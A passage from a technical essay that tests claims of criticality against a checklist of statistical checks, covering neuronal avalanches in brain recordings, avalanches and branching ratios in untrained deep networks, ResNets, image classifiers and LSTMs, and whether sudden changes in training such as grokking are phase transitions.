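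Researchers can't enlarge a brain, so Klaus and colleagues varied the number of electrodes in the analysis instead. They divided each avalanche's size by the number of electrodes, which amounts to assuming $D = 1$ rather than estimating it. The distributions for different numbers of electrodes then fell on one curve, with a sharp drop where the avalanche size equalled the number of electrodes. When they shuffled the timing of the events, the distributions no longer fell on one curve.

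But the number of electrodes doesn't tell us how large the underlying network is. An electrode rarely registers more than one event in an avalanche, so a drop in the distribution of avalanche sizes near the number of electrodes is partly a result of how researchers count. The experiment does establish that avalanches in the real recordings, unlike those in the shuffled ones, extended beyond every set of electrodes the researchers tried.

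### Threshold, time bin and missing neurons

What counts as an avalanche in a brain recording depends on the analyst's choices, including the threshold. Setting it too high can split one avalanche into several, and setting it too low lets in noise. The claim fails if a modest change of threshold turns the power law into an exponential, as happened when Touboul and Destexhe plotted the cat recordings.

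The width of the time bins affects the exponent even more. In *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* (2013), Priesemann and colleagues tested this with electrodes deep in the brains of human patients. As they widened the bins more than a hundredfold, the fitted exponent fell from about 3.1 to about 1.3, because wider bins bridge short silences and so merge small avalanches into large ones. The distribution still looked like a power law throughout, which gives the claim some support. But that range includes 1.5, the exponent the theory predicts, so a match means little unless the researchers fixed the bin width by a rule beforehand. A common rule is to use the average time between successive events anywhere on the array.

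Subsampling is another problem, because electrodes detect only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a piece of cortex. An avalanche that passes through unrecorded neurons seems to stop and start again. Recording more neurons creates the opposite problem. Yu points out that in a large enough sample some neuron is active in nearly every time bin, so a single avalanche might never end. A fair test is to simulate a critical network, discard most of its neurons, and check whether the statistics of the rest match the brain's. If they don't, that particular model of criticality fails. Carvalho and colleagues used this test, and argue that one standard family of critical models explains the observed exponents once subsampling is taken into account.

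### Exponents that have to agree

Stricter tests came from the physics of crackling noise, which occurs when a system responds to a slow, steady push with sudden bursts of many sizes. Earthquakes and the jumps in a magnet's magnetisation are examples. Near a critical point, the exponents for the sizes and durations of these bursts are related.

Let the probability of a size $S$ fall as $S^{-\tau_s}$ and the probability of a duration $T$ as $T^{-\tau_d}$, and let the average size of avalanches that last for a time $T$ grow as $T^{\gamma}$. If sizes stay close to this average, then the avalanches in a narrow range of durations are the same ones as those in the matching range of sizes, so $P(S)\,dS = P(T)\,dT$. Putting $S \propto T^{\gamma}$ into the left side gives a power of $T$ equal to $-\gamma\tau_s + \gamma - 1$, while the power on the right is $-\tau_d$. Setting the two equal gives the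 crackling-noise relation:

$$\frac{\tau_d - 1}{\tau_s - 1} = \gamma$$

For a critical branching process, the left side is $(2-1)/(1.5-1) = 2$. An avalanche that lasts ten times as long should therefore be a hundred times as large.

Yu objects that short derivations like this one assume the link between size and duration, and gives a more general derivation that starts from their joint distribution near a critical point. But the short derivation is still useful because it does not rely on a critical point. It shows that any process will satisfy the relation if its sizes and durations follow power laws and are tightly linked. Satisfying the relation is therefore weaker evidence of criticality than it first appears.

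The claim fails if the measured $\gamma$ differs from the predicted one by more than their combined error. That error can be large, since the formula divides by a small number. If the true exponents are 1.5 and 2, an error of 0.1 in $\tau_s$ changes the predicted $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.67 or 2.5. Researchers often use a $t$-test here and treat the absence of a significant difference as agreement, so a few noisy recordings can easily pass. Reporting a confidence interval for the difference would be better.

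Avalanche shapes offer a related test. For each duration $T$, the analyst averages the activity at each moment across all avalanches of that duration, then divides time by $T$ and height by $T^{\gamma-1}$. Near a critical point, the rescaled curves for short and long avalanches should match. With $\gamma = 1.5$, an avalanche that lasts four times as long should be twice as high before rescaling. The claim fails if the rescaled curves keep different shapes or heights, or if the $\gamma$ that makes them match best differs from the value estimated from sizes and durations.

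Judging a collapse by eye is subjective. According to Yu, one widely available program finds the exponent that gives the best collapse but can't determine whether that collapse is good enough to count. Shaukat and Thivierge developed a formal significance test for this in *Statistical Evaluation of Waveform Collapse Reveals Scale-Free Properties of Neuronal Avalanches* (2016), using six cultures of cortical neurons, but their method does not estimate the exponent.

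### Estimating the branching ratio

A branching process is critical only if its branching ratio, $\sigma$, is 1. Measuring $\sigma$ therefore seems like the most direct test, but the usual method, which estimates it from how activity in one time step predicts activity in the next, gives too low a figure when most neurons are missing from the recording.

Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann corrected for this by comparing activity across several time steps. In a branching process, the correlation between activity now and activity $k$ steps later is proportional to $\sigma^k$. Unrecorded neurons weaken all these correlations by the same factor, so the rate at which they decline with $k$ still gives $\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.98 and subsampling halves every correlation. The one-step correlation is then 0.49, which would suggest a network far from critical if taken as $\sigma$. The two-step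 correlation is 0.480, and dividing it by 0.49 recovers 0.98.

This method gave $\sigma = 0.9875 \pm 0.0105$ for recordings from eight monkeys, five rats and a cat. The claim of exact criticality fails if the range of plausible values excludes 1. Here the upper end of the range is 0.998, and Yu reports that Wilting and Priesemann interpreted the result to mean that the brain stays slightly below the critical point. Small differences in $\sigma$ matter this close to 1. An average burst activates 80 neurons at 0.9875 and 500 at 0.998, while at exactly 1 the average has no limit in an infinite network.

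### Systems that pass without being critical

Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, looked for non-critical systems that pass the tests for criticality. They started with a standard model of cortex by Nicolas Brunel, in which randomly connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons receive external input. With some settings, the simulated neurons fire in irregular bursts separated by silence.

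In this state, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.42, and durations followed one with an exponent of 2.11, both with $p$-values of at least 0.99. The average avalanche shapes collapsed onto a single curve, and the duration cutoff increased in simulations of larger networks. Yet the model was not at a transition. Touboul and Destexhe found similar exponents throughout the range of settings that produce this kind of firing, and the network recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas recovery near a critical point is slow.

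Their second model had no connections between neurons. Its 2,000 neurons fired independently, but all at the same average rate, which wandered randomly over time. The exponents were 1.47 and 1.9, and the shapes collapsed again.

The reason is that a shared rate is enough to mix many different distributions. Suppose the rate changes slowly, and let $x$ be the probability that all the neurons are silent in a given bin. An avalanche of $t$ bins then needs one silent bin, $t$ active ones and another silent one, which has probability $x^2(1-x)^t$. For any fixed $x$ this falls exponentially with $t$. But in a large network that wanders through many rates, small values of $x$ are much more common than large ones, in proportion to $1/x$. Averaging over them gives

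$$\int_0^1 x(1-x)^t\,dx = \frac{1}{(t+1)(t+2)}$$

For long avalanches, this is a power law with an exponent of 2, the same as for a critical branching process, even though no neuron in the model influences any other.

Local field potentials were even less informative. Touboul and Destexhe calculated the signal an electrode would pick up from a simulated network of 5,000 neurons. They got nearly the same power law for durations whether the neurons fired in bursts, fired without pauses or were replaced by independent units with a constant rate.

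Both models failed the crackling-noise relation. In Brunel's network, $\gamma$ was 1.50, but the other two exponents predicted 2.64. For the independent neurons, $\gamma$ was 1.4 and the predicted value was 1.91. The relation therefore seemed able to distinguish critical systems from non-critical systems that resemble them, and Fontenele and colleagues used it for this purpose in 2019. They found that it held, within a specific range of activity, in freely moving and anaesthetised mammals, in nervous tissue from reptiles and in cultured slices of rat cortex.

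Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, objected that Fontenele and colleagues had not tried their method on any system known to be non-critical, so they tried it on such systems themselves, using the same two models. Fontenele and colleagues had fitted power laws only up to a maximum duration, in some cases as short as 15 to 25 bins. When Destexhe and Touboul also limited their fits, a power law fit all 32,000 simulated distributions better than a lognormal did, and many combinations of cutoffs satisfied the crackling-noise relation.

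The formula above suggests why short fits succeed so easily. Its slope on logarithmic axes is 0.83 at one bin, 1.55 at five bins and 1.86 at twenty bins, and it reaches 2 only for long avalanches. Someone who fits only short avalanches therefore gets an exponent that depends on where the fit stops. They also have two cutoffs to choose, one for size and one for duration, so it is not hard to find a pair that produces agreement.

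The brain could still be critical. Destexhe and Touboul say that a system can fail the relation and still be critical, because nobody has established that the brain belongs to the class of systems for which physicists derived it. They object to treating success on the test as sufficient evidence of criticality.

### Beggs's defence

Beggs replied to the critics in 2022, after first making their case stronger. Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, considered a fair coin. Each head moves a counter up by one and each tail moves it down, and an avalanche lasts until the counter returns to zero. Three heads followed by three tails give heights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the duration is 6 and the size is 9. (Runs below zero count as if they were above it.)

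After two billion flips, the exponents were 1.32 for size, 1.49 for duration and 1.50 for $\gamma$, which satisfied the crackling-noise relation to within 2.9%. The shapes collapsed too. The coin's bias even acts as a control parameter, because the power laws disappear if the coin favours heads or tails.

Beggs argues that living networks nevertheless differ from coins, most importantly because their power laws depend on connections between neurons. Picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition, disrupted the power law in slices of cortex, and activity moved back towards it after researchers washed the drug out. Drugs that block excitation also disrupted the power law. In zebrafish larvae, avalanche shapes collapsed less well after a drug closed the direct electrical contacts between cells. None of this should happen if the neurons merely follow a shared input.

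These experiments are good evidence against the model of unconnected neurons but much weaker evidence against Brunel's network, whose neurons interact. Blocking that network's synapses would presumably destroy its power laws too, even though they appear far from any transition. To distinguish a critical network from Brunel's, an experimenter would have to vary the connection strength gradually and show that the signs of criticality appear only near one value.

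Touboul and Destexhe had measured the variety of firing patterns in Brunel's network and found that it did not peak at the boundary between states. Beggs objected that a network driven by random input can produce varied patterns without transmitting anything. In simulations with the random input off, Beggs stimulated different numbers of neurons and measured how much information the response carried about the stimulus. This information peaked at an inhibition strength that approached about 2.95 in larger networks. Activity took longest to die out at almost the same strength, 2.99.

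So Brunel's network seems to have a critical point, at least without outside input. But a living cortex receives input all the time, and the peak shrank when Beggs added random input. The earlier problem also remains, since the network with this input still produces power laws over a wide range of settings.

The last difference is memory. If the fluctuations of a signal grow with the length of the recording $L$ as $L^H$, then $H$ is about 0.5 for a process without memory, such as the coin. Recordings from the human scalp have given values between 0.55 and 0.85. These values rule out the simple coin, but long memory is a poor test of criticality. Beggs acknowledges that a critical branching process by itself has no correlations longer than its longest avalanche, and that a feedback term might give a random walk a long memory.

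The most useful part of the defence is the proposal to test for criticality by first blocking outside sources of randomness and then weakening the connections. Swarms of midges show why the first step matters. Their movements were correlated across the whole swarm, which suggested criticality, but the correlations vanished when researchers shielded the swarms from wind and changing light.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

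Researchers still disagree about how strongly avalanches support the hypothesis that the brain is critical. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, from November 2025, describes long-range correlations and avalanches as the main support for the hypothesis and calls power laws a hallmark of criticality. *Symmetry breaking and avalanche shapes in modular neural networks*, published two months later, says that power laws may not be a sufficient indicator, because non-critical mechanisms can produce them too. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, a November 2026 editorial by Erdi and Ribeiro, calls the idea influential but "continuously debated".

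Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons at once across a wide area of the visual cortex in awake mice. They argue that a narrow field of view misses overlapping avalanches and makes the brain look further below the critical point than it is. When they separated the overlapping patterns, they found several subnetworks at different distances from the critical point, and the ones linked to arousal were closest. If they are right, there is no single answer to whether the brain is critical, because the result depends on which subnetworks a recording mixes together. The separation step is another choice by the analyst, and it needs the same non-critical control as the others.

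### The checklist

The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding. If a claim fails an early check, passing later ones adds little support, unless the early check does not suit the data.

| Check | The claim fails if | Why a pass is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and rival distributions | The data lie far from the power law, or an exponential or lognormal fits clearly better | A shared, fluctuating input also produces power laws |
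| Threshold, time bin and sampling | A modest change replaces the power law with another shape, or the predicted exponent appears only at a setting chosen afterwards | A stable shape can still have a non-critical cause |
| Shuffled surrogate data | The power law survives when shuffling has removed the coordination between units | Shuffling removes shared input along with interactions, so it can't tell them apart |
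| Growth of the cutoff | The cutoff stays put as the system grows | Brunel's network passed away from its transition |
| Collapse of avalanche shapes | Rescaled shapes differ, or need a different $\gamma$ from the one that links size and duration | Unconnected neurons with a shared rate pass |
| Crackling-noise relation | Measured and predicted $\gamma$ differ by more than their error | A fair coin passes, and fits to short avalanches make agreement easy |
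| Branching ratio, corrected for subsampling | The range of plausible values excludes 1 | Values just below 1 are hard to tell from 1 |
| Matched non-critical control | A non-critical model passes the same analysis with the same settings | Other non-critical models might still pass |
| Intervention on input and connections | The signs of criticality vanish without outside input, survive without connections, or persist across a wide range of connection strengths | The intervention may change more than the connections |

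## Do avalanches of activity in artificial networks pass the tests?

Avalanches in artificial networks resemble brain recordings more closely than any other AI data do, so almost the whole checklist applies to them. Artificial networks are also easier to test than brains, because researchers can record every neuron, strengthen the connections or build a larger network.

The most detailed study is by Ghavasieh, John Beggs and colleagues. They conclude that untrained deep networks show the main hallmarks of criticality. Two other groups make related claims about trained networks, using different measurements.

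### How an avalanche crosses the layers

The main networks have 3,000 layers of 25 to 1,000 neurons each. A neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by random weights, adds them up, and passes the total through tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens for large values. The weights follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in a layer. The control parameter is $\sigma_w^2$, and theory puts its critical point at exactly 1 for infinitely wide networks without biases (constants added to each neuron's total).

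Ghavasieh and colleagues feed in random signals with a total strength of 0.1, which is also the threshold for an avalanche. If the strengths in the first four layers are 0.11, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.09, the avalanche has a duration of 3 and a size of 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.06. They draw new weights after every 5,000 inputs and stop at about four million avalanches.

This definition avoids some of the problems with brain recordings. The layers serve as time steps, so there is no bin width to choose, and the input fixes the threshold. Size also counts only the signal above the threshold. In *Timeseries thresholding and the definition of avalanche size*, Villegas, di Santo and colleagues (2019) showed that counting the whole signal down to zero changed the size exponent of a simple random process from 4/3 to an apparent 3/2, the value for a critical branching process.

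### The fit and the scan for straight plots

The plots are straight over more than three orders of magnitude in size and more than two in duration, a far wider range than in most brain recordings. In wide networks, the exponents approach 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration.

Ghavasieh and colleagues estimated the exponents by maximum likelihood with the powerlaw package, but reported no goodness-of-fit $p$-value or comparison with a rival distribution. A low $p$-value would mean little with four million avalanches. The distance between the data and the fit would still be informative, and so would a comparison with a lognormal, since random factors multiply in these networks.

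The avalanches are also not fully independent, because many come from the same network. At 5,000 inputs per set of weights, four million avalanches could come from as few as 800 networks. In a narrow network, the activity vectors produced by different inputs point in nearly the same direction after enough layers, and from then on they grow and shrink together. The longest avalanches from one network may therefore be near copies of each other.

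A more serious problem is how the researchers chose $\sigma_w^2$. The critical value is slightly above 1 in a finite network, so they tried a range of corrections for each width and kept the one that made the plots straightest. The straightness of the plots therefore can't count as evidence. It would have been better to locate the critical point by another measurement and then examine the avalanches there. The exponents could still have failed the test, because choosing the straightest plots does not fix their slope.

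The exponents roughly satisfy the crackling-noise relation. At width 1,000, average size grows with duration to the power 1.53, while the relation gives 1.59 from the other two exponents. The gap is under 4%, and an error of little more than 0.01 in the size exponent would explain it. Avalanche shapes match best with an exponent of $1.58 \pm 0.11$, a range that includes both values.

### A random walk gives the same numbers

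Ghavasieh and colleagues did not run a matched control. A simple one is a random walk without drift, which moves up or down at each step with no overall tendency. The scaling argument for the walk is standard, but the application to these networks given below is new and unpublished.

After $D$ steps, the walk is typically about $\sqrt{D}$ from its starting point. The chance that it has not yet returned falls as $D^{-1/2}$, so the chance that it first returns at step $D$ falls as $D^{-3/2}$. An excursion of length $D$ has a typical height of $\sqrt{D}$, so its area $S$ grows as $D \times \sqrt{D} = D^{3/2}$. The distribution of areas follows from $P(S)\,dS = P(D)\,dD$. Since $D \propto S^{2/3}$,

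$$P(S) \propto D^{-3/2}\,\frac{dD}{dS} \propto S^{-1} \times S^{-1/3} = S^{-4/3}$$

The crackling-noise relation then holds exactly:

$$\frac{3/2 - 1}{4/3 - 1} = \frac{3}{2}$$

| Exponent | Random networks | Random walk | Critical branching process | Experiments on magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.33 ± 0.05 |
| Duration | 1.53 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.50 ± 0.07 |
| Growth of size with duration | 1.53 | 1.5 | 2 | |

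The walk passes other checks too. Laurson, Illa and Alava (2008) found in *The effect of thresholding on temporal avalanche statistics* that raising the threshold leaves the walk's exponents unchanged. Its average excursions also rescale to the same shape, a semicircle. Beggs's coin, described in the previous section, is a random walk of this kind.

Signal strength in these networks should behave like a random walk on a logarithmic scale. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks without the tanh step. With bell-curve weights and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, the squared strength after each layer is exactly the previous value times an independent random factor. Its logarithm is therefore a random walk whose independent steps each have a mean of about $-1/N$ and a variance of about $2/N$. The result also applies to the networks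 that Ghavasieh and colleagues used, at least the wide ones, because a total strength of 0.1 spread over many neurons keeps each neuron in the range where tanh is nearly linear.

Changing $\sigma_w^2$ adds $\ln \sigma_w^2$ to every step, so the drift per layer is

$$\mu \approx \ln \sigma_w^2 - \frac{1}{N}$$

It vanishes when $\sigma_w^2$ is about $1 + 1/N$. The scan for straight plots chose similar corrections:

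| Neurons per layer | Correction chosen by the scan | Correction that removes the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 75 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The match is not exact, but it didn't need to be. A small drift leaves the power law intact up to durations of about $4/(N\mu^2)$, which for the corrections in the table is roughly 1,400 layers or more. (The paper defines the corrections as additions to $\sigma_w^2$ but labels the listed values as additions to $\sigma_w$. If the label is right, the additions to $\sigma_w^2$ are about twice as large and still within a factor of two of $1/N$.)

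The walk may also explain why the measured slope, 1.53, is slightly above 1.5. The logarithm of the strength follows the walk, but Ghavasieh and colleagues measured the strength itself, which exaggerates the tallest excursions. For width 1,000, this raises the slope to about 1.51 for avalanches of 10 layers and 1.54 for avalanches of 100.

So a single number, multiplied at each step by a random factor, would produce nearly the same avalanches as a layer of 1,000 neurons. Two of the tests can't locate the critical point in this system, because a constant drift doesn't change the average shape or area of excursions of a given length. The drift changes how common each duration is, but it gives the same total push to every path that starts and ends at the threshold after $D$ steps.

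### Does a walk without drift count as critical?

A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that the absence of drift itself requires tuning. At width 1,000, lowering $\sigma_w^2$ from 1.001 to 0.99 would cut avalanches off at around 33 layers. With $\sigma_w^2$ well above 1, many signals would grow until tanh limited them, and their avalanches would not end within the network. Brunel's model of cortex, by contrast, produced power laws across a wide range of settings.

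*A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) proposes using the width of that range to distinguish a critical point from a whole phase with long-range correlations. It describes a brain model with slowly recovering resources, in which power laws persist while the recovery time varies more than threefold. The artificial networks look much more like a system at a single critical point. The random walk therefore describes what happens at this particular critical point and is not an alternative to criticality here.

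It is therefore unclear what the avalanches add to the known result that signals neither grow nor shrink on average near $\sigma_w^2 = 1$. The power laws follow from that balance and the random weights, so they are not evidence that the neurons cooperate as they might in a brain.

The case for a shared universality class is even weaker. A universality class is a group of systems that have the same exponents near their critical points even though their details differ. Ghavasieh and colleagues put the random networks in the same class as magnets that produce Barkhausen noise, the crackle they make as their magnetisation changes. But the plain random walk matches the magnet experiments at least as well as the networks do. The group's own theory for infinitely wide networks also points to a different class, mean-field directed percolation, which has the avalanche exponents of a critical branching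 process.

The study also extrapolates the exponents to infinite width while keeping the depth at 3,000. Hanin and Nica show that the signal stops fluctuating in that limit, so there would be no avalanches to measure. A proper test of finite-size scaling would make the networks deeper as well as wider and check whether the longest avalanches grow as predicted. The study does not report how the cutoff grows.

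Its results on learning are more useful. Ghavasieh and colleagues trained networks of 300 layers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, starting from different values of $\sigma_w^2$ and of the variance of the biases. Learning began close to where the signal was most sensitive to $\sigma_w^2$, and the two locations were correlated at 0.98 for digits and 0.99 for photographs. They measured accuracy only on training images, so these results are about whether a network can learn at all, not how well it handles new images. Much of the result can be explained without avalanches, because a very deep network can't learn much if its input has faded away by the last layer.

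Even then, the networks are only near a critical point. Biases and inputs of the strength that practitioners normally use both smooth out the sharp transition, so Ghavasieh and colleagues call the networks "quasi-critical". Their evidence is about networks before training, and they do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because a task introduces its own scales.

### ResNets

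Ghavasieh and colleagues also tested three untrained ResNets, image-recognition networks in which each block adds its result to a copy of its input. The networks have up to 60, 158 and 464 layers if every operation counts as a layer. Signal strength varies greatly between operations, so each layer has its own threshold, set zero, one, two or three standard deviations above that layer's average signal strength.

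The exponents stayed close together at all four thresholds, and average avalanche size grew roughly as the square of duration, as in a critical branching process but not in the random networks. Ghavasieh and colleagues acknowledge that the power laws and the crackling-noise relation are weaker here and that large avalanches show runaway growth, but still conclude that ResNets operate near a critical point.

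That conclusion is premature. A network of 60 layers cannot produce durations across two orders of magnitude. The size exponent may also come from the design of the networks. Every avalanche starts at the first layer, so all avalanches of a given duration pass through the same operations. If later operations have larger fluctuations, average size will grow faster with duration whether or not the network is critical.

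A random walk is a natural control for artificial networks too. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) finds that signal strength in simple residual networks nearly follows geometric Brownian motion, so its logarithm nearly follows a random walk. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) similarly finds that the output of an untrained residual network is roughly a lognormal factor times a Gaussian vector. Real ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which rescales signals, so these results are inconclusive for them. But the results do show that the first control to run is a random walk with each layer's measured fluctuations, analysed in the same way as the network's activity.

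Ghavasieh and colleagues also varied the scale factor in batch normalisation and found that activity changed most sharply near a value of 1. A crossover can also produce a peak in the rate of change. Comparing the three ResNets can't establish whether the peak sharpens with network size, because they also differ in design.

### Image classifiers without avalanches

Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, make a broader claim about trained networks. They examined 80 image classifiers and argue that a decade of progress has moved successful networks towards criticality. They do not measure avalanches. Instead they use two numbers:

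$$\sigma = \frac{a_{\text{out}}}{a_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \frac{1}{L}\ln \Lambda_0$$

Here $a_{\text{in}}$ and $a_{\text{out}}$ are the average activity of the input and output layers, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\Lambda_0$ is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change in its input. They call $\sigma$ a branching parameter and $\lambda_0$ a Lyapunov exponent, and define criticality as $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$.

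All 80 networks had a $\lambda_0$ above 0, and the more accurate ones tended to have values closer to 0. The two measures of dynamics accounted for 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for measures of network size. But newer networks also benefit from better training methods, which could improve accuracy and reduce $\lambda_0$ independently of each other.

Neither $\sigma$ nor $\lambda_0$ reliably measures distance from a critical point. Doubling all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer doubles $\sigma$ and raises $\lambda_0$ by $\ln 2/L$, but the network still chooses the same class for every image because every output score doubles. Also, $\Lambda_0$ describes the most stretched direction, not a typical one. In a very wide random network with ten equal layers and no tanh step, random-matrix theory gives a $\lambda_0$ of about 0.17 even when the average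 signal neither grows nor shrinks. A positive $\lambda_0$ is therefore weak evidence that a network is above its critical point.

Vock and Meisel also report a finite-size effect in untrained networks, where the critical connection strength fell with width $N$ roughly as $N^{-0.545}$. Most of this decline arises simply because they did not divide the weight variance by $N$. A sum of $N$ random terms grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so the weights must shrink as $N^{-0.5}$ to keep the signal steady.

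Their best evidence comes from adding a penalty to training that pulls $\lambda_0$ towards a chosen target. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose for all four ways of setting the initial weights and was highest with $\lambda_0$ near 0. In another experiment, they trained an image generator for 40 generations on its own output. Without the penalty, a classifier trained on the final images did no better than chance (10%), and with it the accuracy was 94.7%. Controlling signal growth clearly helped in these cases, but a penalty on extreme sensitivity could help even without a critical point, and they did not test for fluctuations at all scales in any of these experiments.

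A follow-up by Vock and Meisel (2026), *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, complicates the claim that criticality is best for performance. Each neuron in their networks strengthens some of its incoming connections if its activity is below a threshold and weakens some if it is above. Networks that started on either side of balance moved to $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$. The rule nearly guarantees $\sigma = 1$, because the threshold is the average activity of the input, but it doesn't guarantee $\lambda_0 = 0$.

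Ordinary training alone gave higher accuracy than ordinary training combined with the rule, even though it drove $\lambda_0$ upwards. The more strongly the rule held the network near balance, the worse the network performed. This shows that a network can move away from this critical point and still learn better than one held there. It doesn't show that criticality itself is harmful, because the rule ignores the task and often pushes weights against the direction of training.

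### Recurrent networks

*Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ren and Feng, 2026) comes closest to the methods used on brains. Ren and Feng trained LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The networks had 8 to 128 units, with 28 training runs for each size. A unit counted as active when its value was more than a set number of standard deviations from its average. An avalanche was an unbroken sequence of active steps, as in the brain recordings, and its size was the total number of activations.

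In the 8-unit networks, avalanche sizes appeared to follow a power law with a cut-off after about 30 passes through the training data, which is also when most networks performed best. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 standard deviations preserved the shape of the distribution but changed the exponent substantially. In networks of 16 units or more, avalanche sizes generally did not follow a power law.

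The definition of an avalanche could produce much of this pattern. If units were independent and their activity followed a bell curve, all eight would be silent in about 5% of steps with a threshold of 1 standard deviation and 69% with a threshold of 2, so the threshold strongly affects where avalanches end. With 128 such units and a threshold of 1.5, a silent step would occur about once in 100 million, and nearly every review would be one long avalanche. Real units are correlated, which makes silence more common, but applying the same rule to all sizes still treats large and small networks differently.

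The branching ratio is better evidence because it doesn't depend on silent steps. Using Wilting and Priesemann's correction for missing neurons, Ren and Feng got values approaching 0.9 in the smallest networks and lower values in larger ones. A version without any threshold gave similar results. At 0.9, an average burst activates only 10 units, far fewer than at the ratio estimated for animal cortex, though Ren and Feng describe the smallest networks as near-critical. Distance from the critical point didn't obviously reduce performance, since most networks reached a test accuracy of about 87% whatever their size.

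Ren and Feng's own explanation also weakens the case for criticality. They propose that each review produces a branching process with its own ratio, always below 1, and that averaging over many reviews gives a power law with an exponent above 3/2, followed by a cut-off. The pooled avalanches can therefore look critical although no single review produces critical activity. This is much like the mixture of firing rates in Touboul and Destexhe's control.

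### Verdicts, test by test

The random networks have a real balance point, but their avalanche statistics are weak evidence of anything beyond it. The claim about ResNets is undecided. The evidence from trained image classifiers supports a link between moderate signal growth and good performance, but it does not test for criticality in the physicist's sense. Ren and Feng's data are evidence against criticality in the larger LSTMs and do not establish it in the smallest.

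| Check | Random networks (Ghavasieh and colleagues) | ResNets (Ghavasieh and colleagues) | Image classifiers (Vock and Meisel) | LSTMs (Ren and Feng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit and rival distributions | Incomplete: no $p$-value or rival | Incomplete, with a short range of durations | Not tested: no avalanches | Incomplete for 8 units; no power law in most larger networks |
| Threshold, time bin and sampling | Threshold fixed by a rule, but $\sigma_w^2$ chosen for straightness | Passes at four thresholds | Does not apply | Mixed: the shape holds but the exponent moves |
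| Shuffled surrogate data | Not run; a random walk would survive shuffling | Not run | Does not apply | Not run |
| Growth of the cutoff | Not reported; depth stayed fixed | Not testable across different designs | Not tested | Fails, though the definition of an avalanche may be to blame |
| Collapse of avalanche shapes | Passes, as a random walk does | Not reported | Does not apply | Not reported |
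| Crackling-noise relation | Passes to within 4%, as a random walk does | Approximate | Does not apply | Not reported |
| Branching ratio | Not measured; chosen settings imply little drift | Not measured | A different measure, which depends on output scale | Fails: about 0.9 at most |
| Matched non-critical control | Not run; a driftless walk matches, but is itself finely tuned | Not run | Not run | A mixture of subcritical processes gives a similar power law |
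| Intervention on input and connections | Passes: power laws need $\sigma_w^2$ close to one value | Partial: activity changes fastest near one setting | Mixed: a penalty helped accuracy, a later rule reduced it | Not run |

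## Are sudden changes during a training run phase transitions?

Ordinary growth can produce a training curve that looks like a phase transition, staying flat for thousands of steps and then rising sharply. Suppose that a general rule contributes a share $x$ of a network's answers, and that $x$ grows at a rate proportional to $x(1-x)$, as the infected share of a population does in a simple epidemic. If $x$ starts at one in a billion and at first grows 2.7-fold every 100 steps, it takes about 2,070 steps to reach one half, but only 440 to rise from 10% to 90%. This model has no threshold, and the curve need not be any steeper in a larger network.

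Even a genuine threshold is hard to recognise from measurements at a single system size. If an order parameter rises over a range of 0.05 in the control parameter, that range might keep shrinking in larger systems, as in a phase transition, or stop shrinking at 0.04, as in a crossover, and the original curve is consistent with both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that grokking experiments usually have no built-in limit in which the change could become perfectly sharp.

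### A transition that turned out to be a crossover

Physicists often measure fluctuations as well as steepness, usually with the susceptibility, $\chi = N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$, where $N$ is the number of units and $m$ is the order parameter averaged over them. If distant parts of a system fluctuate independently, the variance of the average falls as $1/N$ and $\chi$ stays constant. At a transition the parts fluctuate together, so the peak in $\chi$ grows with system size. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) uses this growth to argue that a model of associative memory has a genuine transition.

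The same test can also show that a rapid change is not a phase transition. As the early universe cooled, free quarks and gluons combined into particles such as protons, and physicists had long disagreed about whether this was a phase transition. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2008), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition*, simulated the change in volumes that differed by a factor of up to eight. In a first-order transition, the susceptibility peak would have been eight times higher in the largest volume than in the smallest, but it did not grow. After correcting for the grid used in the simulations, they extrapolated the inverse of the peak height to infinite volume. A phase transition requires a value of zero, but they got 22 ± 2, so the change was a crossover.

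An eightfold range of sizes, though not large, was enough because theory predicted how much the peak should grow and the peak had already stopped growing. A peak that is still growing at the largest size tested is harder to interpret because it may level off at larger sizes.

### Grokking with a prime number as the size

Bi and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to apply such tests to grokking. Their networks learn addition modulo a prime $p$, which serves as the system size. The control parameter is the training fraction $f$, the share of the $p^2$ possible sums that a network sees during training. A network only memorises the examples if it sees too few, but learns the rule if it sees enough. The tests therefore concern the boundary between these two outcomes and do not directly address the sudden improvement during training that made grokking famous.

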